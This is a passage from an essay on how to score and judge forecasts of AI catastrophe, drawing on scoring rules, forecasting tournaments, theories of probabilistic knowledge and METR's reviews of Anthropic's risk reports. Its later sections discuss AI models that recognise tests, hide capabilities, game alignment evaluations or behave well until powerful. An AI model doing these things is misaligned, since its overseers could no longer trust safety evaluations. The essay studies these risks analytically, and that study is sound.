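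A theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish explains the difference. The earlier example of rain tickets was a special case of it, in which every price was equally likely. In general, suppose a safeguard costs a fraction q of the loss it would prevent. Someone who maximises expected value buys it if her credence in the danger is above q. If the danger is real and she didn't buy, she is worse off by 1 − q than she could have been. If there was no danger and she did buy, she has wasted q. Now average these losses over every threshold q, giving each a weight m(q), which is the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold multiplied by the expected stakes. The penalties for a credence c are then

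- if the proposition is true, the integral of (1 − q)m(q) from c to 1;
- if it is false, the integral of q × m(q) from 0 to c.

Schervish proved that this always yields a proper score, and a strictly proper one if every range of thresholds has positive weight. Apart from uninteresting exceptions, every proper score comes from some choice of weights. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. The weight 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the logarithmic score, because the first integral becomes −ln c and the second becomes −ln(1 − c).

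The logarithmic weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. Ben and Fay would act differently only in decisions with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. That range has 0.9% of the total weight under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score it has about as much weight as the range from 50% to 91%.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) uses the theorem to argue that the right score for a credence depends on the decisions a person expects to face. Levinstein cares a lot whether the probability that his house burns down next year is 1% or 0.01%, because he would pay much more for insurance in the first case. So his losses near zero look roughly logarithmic. But he would treat one in a million and one in ten million alike, and there the logarithmic score exaggerates the difference. For rain, he cares mostly about thresholds near 50%.

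Precautions against a catastrophe that could kill billions are worth taking even at low probabilities, so the logarithmic score seems closer to what a policymaker needs. But Levinstein assumes that neither a person's act nor her credence affects whether the event happens. That is true of stockpiling food, which helps people through a disaster without making it less likely. A law that slows AI development is meant to make catastrophe less likely, so whether to pass it depends on how probable catastrophe is with the law and without it. A score for a single p(doom) doesn't measure how well someone has judged those two probabilities.

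In 2016, Pettigrew defended the Brier score as the only legitimate score. On that view, Ben and Fay are almost equally accurate whatever happens. Pettigrew could consistently add that their small difference in accuracy matters a great deal in practice because the stakes are so high. But the Brier score is still a poor guide to whose estimate to use for a decision.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

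Since nobody can wait for the outcome, researchers have looked for other ways to tell good forecasts from bad ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 89 were experts. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with others of their own kind. The organisers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median probabilities for disasters caused by AI:

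| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that the population falls below 5,000. Permanent disempowerment without mass death counts as neither, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with Ana's and Ben's. If humanity survives until 2100, that would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction over the AI experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

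The debates changed hardly anyone's estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully updating on subtle evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of their existing views, with little risk of embarrassment because the outcomes were so far off. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long term. This is some reason to suspect their long-term numbers, although a danger that is in fact decades away would also produce moderate short-term forecasts and high long-term ones.

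Timing explains only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or change the world as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. (The question didn't require AI to be the cause.) The two groups' medians still differed sixfold under this assumption, unlike Ana's and Ben's estimates, which matched once they assumed superintelligence.

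Answers this small may also not express settled credences at all. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader points out that in the tournament's survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered estimates by six orders of magnitude, which is like going from 1% to one in a hundred million. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected. That is plausible, but the reader wanted someone to test it, since even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups.

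### Short-term accuracy as a guide

If the people who did best on questions with known answers also agreed about long-term risk, we would have some reason to trust their view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that resolved first. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

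Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month. For the results on three other AI tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The true ratio is much lower because general progress in AI drives all four. The results also concern how fast AI improves, which is only one part of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

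The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change in both fields, which helped them on climate technology but hurt them in the other field. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than the simple rule of predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rule's success partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions would also improve Ben's score, whether or not he had thought about them.

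Participants' short-term accuracy was almost completely uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. With only 38 questions, the tournament could have missed a modest relationship, and the next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. For now, participants' records give almost no help in choosing between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

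The same difficulty arises with AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters on questions that have since been resolved. A model that predicts these outcomes as well as a superforecaster may be very useful, but its record is no better evidence about its estimate of extinction risk than a superforecaster's record would be about theirs.

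### Scoring forecasters against one another

Another approach replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. They reason that if everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to look for it too.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports a test of this on questions whose answers would become known. The researchers recruited 1,284 people online to do ten forecasting tasks each. They paid one group by an ordinary proper score and another for predicting the forecasts of a separate set of superforecasters, while a third group had no such incentive. The group predicting superforecasters spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the group paid by the proper score.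 It was slightly less accurate, but the difference wasn't significant, and both groups were more accurate than the third.

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method for questions that resolve after 2030. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. Among AI experts in the top fifth by this measure, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. But the 0.24% median comes from only five people, and superforecasters did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may have predicted each other well because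 they already knew each other's views.

Srinivasan and Karger (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, develop a more sophisticated version. Forecasters report one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports, and after every report there is some chance that the market closes. Most forecasters are then paid according to how close their reports were to the last report, which comes from the forecaster who has seen the most information. The penalty is the expected logarithmic score with the last report in place of the true probability, so it is lowest when a forecaster's report matches the last one. Srinivasan and Karger prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting while everyone else is honest.

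That result concerns honesty, and honest forecasters can all be wrong in the same way. In the experiment with 1,284 people, the superforecasters' answers were worth predicting because superforecasters are good at such questions. Nobody has shown that they, or anyone else, are good at estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, so anyone paid to predict other forecasters in a later tournament could adjust those slightly. Forecasts would then converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

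Predictions of opinion are also easy to mistake for predictions of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts what share of its panelists would say that AI in 2030 most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, and the panel's first report presented this as the probability of the scenario. But an expert could be certain what 2030 will be like and still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

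### The newer panels

Later studies show that the disagreement has persisted. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that, in a survey, the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group gave a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Such questions are more useful than waiting until 2100, when the absence of a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

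The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Their median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI is merely a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. By 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%. The 10% is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but the earlier estimate wasn't conditional on rapid progress and came from different people, so the similarity doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same.

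A later version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% to human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points.

LEAP also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, a forecast that people can score within a few decades. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about harm on this scale, so their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

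Even near-term forecasts can be awkward to score. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This clearly didn't count under the question's rule, because Anthropic had already released the models, but someone who expected governments to start restricting powerful AI very soon was surely right about what mattered.

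### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates like these should have no role in public policy. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can reason from past cases, as insurers do with accident records, but nothing in the past is much like extinction caused by AI. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, whose size and frequency follow a regular pattern, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement, which makes sense only if she has a good record on similar questions.

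Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the third way fails partly because a record of forecasts can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose F knows the true probability of every event she forecasts, and G also knows it but never says less than 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

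The figures are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the 99% where they agree, and that luck would cancel out. A similar calculation then gives roughly 100,000 forecasts on either score, only about 1,000 of them for events less than 1% likely. Larger exaggerations would show up sooner. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and her figure is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. So it is possible to detect people who exaggerate small risks in general. But there aren't 300 independent events resembling an AI catastrophe, and someone who forecasts floods and plane crashes very well may still forecast superintelligence very badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the lack of similar cases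 therefore still stands, and it provided most of the support for their conclusion anyway.

They also suspect that estimates are too high, partly because believing that AI will change the world is a reason to become an AI researcher, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. That seems right, though selection can also work in the other direction, since people who think a technology will kill everyone often decline to build it. Their other reason is weaker. They say that a forecaster with only a vague estimate should report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic penalty for calling a real danger impossible is infinite. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, under a proper scoring rule she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. If she thinks probabilities of 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, the probability axioms make her credence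 5.05%, and she should report that even though it may look like exaggeration.

The most natural reply is that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. A reader commenting on the essay asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, and even likely to increase the risk, if nobody can estimate it. They recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader answers that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Schervish's thresholds make this objection more precise. A government that rejects a precaution worth taking at any probability above 2% is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if no official has estimated it.

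Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government needs more than a credence. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates to everyone else. This claim about legitimacy doesn't depend on any fact about scoring. It is most convincing for burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download, and much less convincing as an objection to funding research. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that better forecasts would be worth having even if the gains in information were modest and reached only one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake.

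Still, the demand for justification concerns what a forecaster can show other people, and a credence can be excellent even when its owner can show very little. Suppose the biology teacher reads 20% on a label from a working printer, takes out a fly, and then drops both the fly and the jar, so that the insects escape and the label is ruined. She can no longer prove anything about the fly, but her credence is as good as it was before. Similarly, Ana may have judged the evidence of 2026 perfectly and be unable to convince anyone. On the accuracy-first view, this makes her credence no worse, because being able to prove its quality is a separate and mostly practical benefit.

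Ana can't get that benefit from her score on the catastrophe itself, but before 2036 she can say how likely she thinks superintelligence is by 2030, what she expects safety tests to find, and how much each result would change her 20% estimate. People could score some of those forecasts within a few years. Good scores would not prove her right about the catastrophe, because they would not test whether dangerous technology leads to disaster, but Ben would have to explain why he had expected something else.

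## When an estimate of AI catastrophe would count as knowledge

Suppose the evidence in 2026 supports a 20% chance of catastrophe, and four people each estimate 20%. Ana has spent a year weighing the evidence with skill. Hugh has a hunch. Rita lists ten past technologies that experts once called dangerous, judges that two of them led to disasters, and takes two in ten as her estimate. Mia reads the figure in a newsletter that is nearly always accurate, but this time someone mistyped the 2% it meant to report from a careless study.

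All four will get a Brier penalty of 0.64 if the catastrophe happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, and they will tie on every other scoring rule too. On the knowledge view, some of them have still done better than others.

Hugh doesn't know that the catastrophe is 20% likely, because nothing connects his number to the evidence. Mia had good reason to trust the newsletter, so her credence is justified. But it is right only because a typing error turned a bad estimate into a good one, so it isn't knowledge, like Smith's belief about the ten coins. Ana's credence is accurate because of her ability, as Konek requires, and she has the strongest claim to knowledge. But she could have reasoned just as well and still lacked knowledge if developers had faked the safety tests she relied on.

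Rita's case is the hardest to judge. She used real evidence, and many forecasters recommend starting from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Whether her estimate counts as knowledge depends on how much AI resembles the technologies on her list.

### Judging methods instead of credences

An accuracy-first philosopher can say that the four credences are equally good and that only the methods differ. If Hugh's hunches are random, his method does badly on expected accuracy, just as trusting the biology teacher's faulty printer did.

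It doesn't show that Mia's method is bad. Suppose the newsletter usually reports sound estimates but misprints one figure in 200, and each misprint adds 0.1 to the expected penalty of a reader who trusts it. On average, misprints add only 0.0005 to her expected penalty. Trusting the newsletter is a good method, and this time it also gave her an accurate credence. A veritist could describe her method more narrowly, as copying that one figure, and call it bad because the figure had nothing to do with AI. But we can make almost any method look good or bad by choosing how to describe it. For example, if we describe Hugh's method as "giving this catastrophe 20%", it is exactly as good as Ana's.

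The accuracy-first philosopher does better to ask how useful each estimate would be to someone else. A reader who knew how all four were produced would expect using Ana's to make their own estimate more accurate, but would ignore Mia's, because a typing error is not evidence about AI. This explains why we would rather consult Ana, but unlike the knowledge view, it doesn't imply that anything is wrong with Mia's own credence.

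Comparing methods by expected accuracy also requires choosing whose expectations to use. On a strictly proper score, each forecaster expects her own credence to do best, so all four will endorse 20%. Asking them about their methods won't help much, since Hugh may be convinced that his hunches are excellent. If Ben assesses them, he expects each to score the same 0.0361 worse by saying 20% instead of 1%.

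We could judge each method by its past results on similar questions instead of its expected accuracy, but no forecaster has a track record on AI catastrophes. The remaining option is to use the probabilities that the evidence supports. Most people probably have these in mind when they say that Ana's method is better than Hugh's. But as with Ben's embarrassment, the value of accuracy doesn't explain why we should use those probabilities instead of the forecaster's own.

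### Elwood at the rodeo

Moss discusses a legal case that bears on Rita's estimate. In MacFarlane's summary, the organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the audience climbed over the fence to avoid paying. They want to sue Elwood, an arbitrary audience member. In a civil case they have to show only that their claim is more likely than not, and the statistics justify a credence of 0.6 that Elwood climbed the fence. Yet it seems wrong for a court to find against him. The same argument would succeed against everyone in the audience, including the 40% who paid.

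Moss (2018) proposes in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Legal Proof* that the court needs a credence above 0.5 that is also knowledge. She thinks the statistics don't provide this, because the court can't rule out that Elwood is an exception to the generalisation about the crowd. If a steward had seen someone on the fence who looked like Elwood, the court might be no more confident, but it would have evidence about him in particular.

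"Exception" has to mean something like a person who always pays, in which case Elwood is much less than 60% likely to have climbed the fence. It can't just mean that he paid, because a credence of 0.6 already leaves a 40% chance of that. But the lottery player can't rule out that her ticket is special either, and Moss says she can know that it has probably lost. Moss holds that people have to rule out only the relevant possibilities, so why is it relevant that Elwood might be an exception?

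Moss answers with a moral norm she calls the rule of consideration. When we form an opinion about a person from statistics about a group, we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that this person may be an exception. The duty makes that possibility relevant, so a court that can't rule it out doesn't know how likely it is that Elwood climbed the fence. We have no such duty when we form opinions about lottery tickets. The account may also explain what is wrong with racial profiling.

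Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account of legal proof depends crucially on this rule, and that we should reject the account. The dependence is awkward because a duty to consider Elwood as an individual might forbid a verdict against him whatever the court knows. It is also strange that two people with equally good statistics could differ in what they know because one is thinking about a man and the other about a fly. Some philosophers accept that moral considerations can affect what people know, but that is a large assumption to make to explain a case about tickets.

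The rule doesn't apply naturally to Rita, because she doesn't wrong AI by grouping it with asbestos and leaded petrol. Someone could extend the rule to say that she owes it to the people at risk to consider whether AI is exceptional, just as a drug regulator owes patients more than a look at the average safety record of past drugs. But that would be a different rule and would need its own defence.

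There is a simpler reason to doubt that Rita knows. She would have found two disasters among her ten technologies whether the probability of an AI catastrophe was 2% or 60%. The biology teacher's working label also gives a statistic, but it would have changed with the proportion of carriers, and she took her fly at random from the jar. AI was not picked at random from the history of technology, and Rita knows things that set it apart from asbestos, such as that companies are building it to act on its own. Her evidence therefore makes it a live possibility that AI is an exception, even without moral considerations.

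This doesn't fully explain the rodeo case. If the organisers had chosen Elwood by drawing a seat number at random, his case would be just like the fly's, and it would still seem unfair to make him pay. A duty to individuals may well be part of the explanation in law, even if it has nothing to do with knowledge.

Rita could restrict her list to technologies that share AI's most important features. Her rate would then depend more on what AI is like, but she would have fewer cases to count, and perhaps none. Starting from the base rate and adjusting it for what is special about AI seems more sensible. But the larger the adjustments, the more her claim to knowledge depends on them rather than on the base rate.

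### Asking about sensitivity and safety

Long before 2036, an assessor can ask whether an estimate is sensitive, that is, whether it would have been different if the risk had been different. Ana can answer by describing what she would have expected to see at another level of risk, and what she would then have concluded. For instance, she might say that if the risk had been about 2%, AI systems would probably have become easier to correct as they became more capable, and she would have given a figure below 5%. The assessor can check whether she used such evidence. If nothing Ana read could have changed her estimate, her year of work doesn't make it better than Hugh's.

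Mia's estimate fails this test because the careless study and the typing error would probably have been the same at any level of risk. Rita's fails too, except for any adjustments she has made for AI itself.

The assessor can test an estimate's safety by checking whether it stays about the same under small changes in method. If Rita reclassified one technology, her answer would become 10% or 30%. If she added thirty technologies that had caused no disaster, it would become 5%. Her method gives her no way to decide which list is right.

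Ana's estimate is less fragile, but it could still have been different. She multiplied a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does, which gives 20%. If other equally careful analysts with the same material would put the first number anywhere from 40% to 60% and the second anywhere from 30% to 50%, then she could easily have arrived at anything from 12% to 30%.

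A stable estimate isn't necessarily safe. Hugh might say 20% however anyone words the question. Analysts who trained together might agree because they make the same mistake. Changing the method slightly can show that an estimate is unsafe, but an estimate that stays the same may still be badly wrong.

### Knowing that the risk is at least 5%

If Ana could so easily have said 12% or 30%, she probably doesn't know that the catastrophe is exactly 20% likely. But she would have given at least 5% in every one of those cases, so she may know something less precise, with the content

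{p : p(D) ≥ 0.05}.

MacFarlane introduces Moss's view with an equally coarse example of knowledge, that it is between 50% and 90% likely to snow tomorrow. *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* takes examples from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If the panel's models are reliable, it seems right to say scientists know that warming will more likely than not exceed 4°C by 2100 without further measures to cut emissions. They could know this without knowing whether the probability is 55% or 70%.

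Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%", which CBS News reported, is also a coarse claim. It is easier to know than an exact figure, but it still needs good support. If Hugh said "at least 5%" on a hunch, he wouldn't know that either.

A coarse claim can be precise enough for a decision. If a government knows only that the risk of AI catastrophe is at least 5%, it knows enough to take a precaution that is worth taking whenever the risk is above 2%. It would need a better estimate to decide on a precaution that is worth taking only when the risk is above 15%.

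Ana's coarse claim also has to pass the test of sensitivity, which it fails if she would still have said "at least 5%" had the risk been 1%. She would have said so if her evidence came mainly from safety tests that would have given the same results at 1% and at 20%. In that case she would not have known even the coarse claim, although every small change in her method left her estimate above 5%.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

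METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the safety claims companies make about them, has had to judge probabilities in roughly this position. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on the risks from its models as of 15 July. It concluded that misalignment, where a model has aims or habits its developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

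Jurkovic and colleagues don't discuss theories of knowledge, so the claim that they accepted an estimate while doubting its sensitivity is an interpretation, not METR's own account. They thought "low" was probably right, but they weren't confident that Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion if "low" had been wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some reasons for this doubt among its limitations. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may have stronger hidden capabilities. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests of their alignment.

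On this interpretation, "the risk is low" could be a true and reasonable opinion without being knowledge, but it could also be knowledge. METR relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities, which are probably easier to observe than their aims, so that part of the case may be sensitive even if the alignment tests aren't. Doubting that a method would detect a problem also doesn't show that it wouldn't. Many philosophers think that someone can know something without knowing that they know it, so METR's doubt doesn't prove that nobody knew the risk was low.

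The accuracy-first view can explain much of METR's caution too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a safe model has a 95% chance of passing the tests. If a dangerous model has only a 10% chance of passing, a pass should lower her credence in danger to about 1.2%. If it has an 80% chance, a pass should lower her credence only to about 8.6%. So conditionalizing is already enough to keep her from taking much comfort in an insensitive test, and she can expect to become more accurate by finding a better one. The two views disagree about whether the 8.6% is good enough, since it may be the best credence she can have on her evidence and still fall short of knowledge.

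METR (2026) had raised the issue in March, when it named the "sensitivity of the alignment assessment" as its primary disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In testing, sensitivity is the ability to detect a problem that exists, which is close to the philosophers' meaning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's tests. A reckless model would probably have caused trouble in that time, though a patient one might not have.

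In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, but did not offer another in its place.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The threshold gives a warning only if Anthropic notices when a model crosses it, so METR's doubt is also about whether Anthropic would notice the risk increasing.

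The sensitivity of METR's October review is also open to question, because Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it. METR reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions didn't change during the publication process. This is reassuring about the published review, but it doesn't show whether the public would have seen a much harsher one.

### Do the tests assume the answer?

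The comparison of the four forecasters was based on the assumption that 20% was right. If Ben's 1% is right instead, Mia was wrong rather than lucky, and Ana didn't know either. An assessor needs some idea of the right number even to say that Ana could not easily have been badly wrong. It may seem that nobody can use these tests without first settling how likely the catastrophe is.

This objection succeeds against anyone who hopes to certify an estimate as knowledge, since only someone who shares Ana's 20% can call it knowledge. But an assessor who is undecided between 1% and 20% can still criticize Hugh's and Rita's methods, because whether those methods would have responded to a different level of risk doesn't depend on the actual level.

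The assessor can even make the comparison in terms of accuracy. Suppose she thinks the right figure might be 2%, 20% or 50%. One method gives 20% in every case, while another gives 5%, 20% and 45% respectively. Each method adds the following to the expected Brier penalty:

| Right figure | Method that always gives 20% | Method that responds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0324 | 0.0009 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
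| 50% | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |

The responsive method does better in two of the three cases and equally well in the third, so the assessor should prefer it unless she is certain that 20% is right. A veritist, who values only accuracy, can accept this argument and therefore has a reason to care about sensitivity too.

But the assessor has to know how each method would respond, and disagreement about the risk can make that hard to settle. Someone who is very worried about AI may expect a dangerous model to behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed, so she will think good test results are almost as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Someone less worried may expect dangerous models to misbehave in small ways first, and so find the same results reassuring. They disagree about the tests' sensitivity for much the same reasons that they disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

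Experiments can settle part of this. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and hide it, then see whether auditors find the problem. Anthropic cites its experience with adversarially designed training as evidence that its models are unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. If auditors miss a planted problem, people who are worried about catastrophe and people who aren't should both conclude that the audit isn't sensitive enough. Even auditors who find it may miss a problem that arose by accident in a more capable model, and people will disagree about how likely that is.
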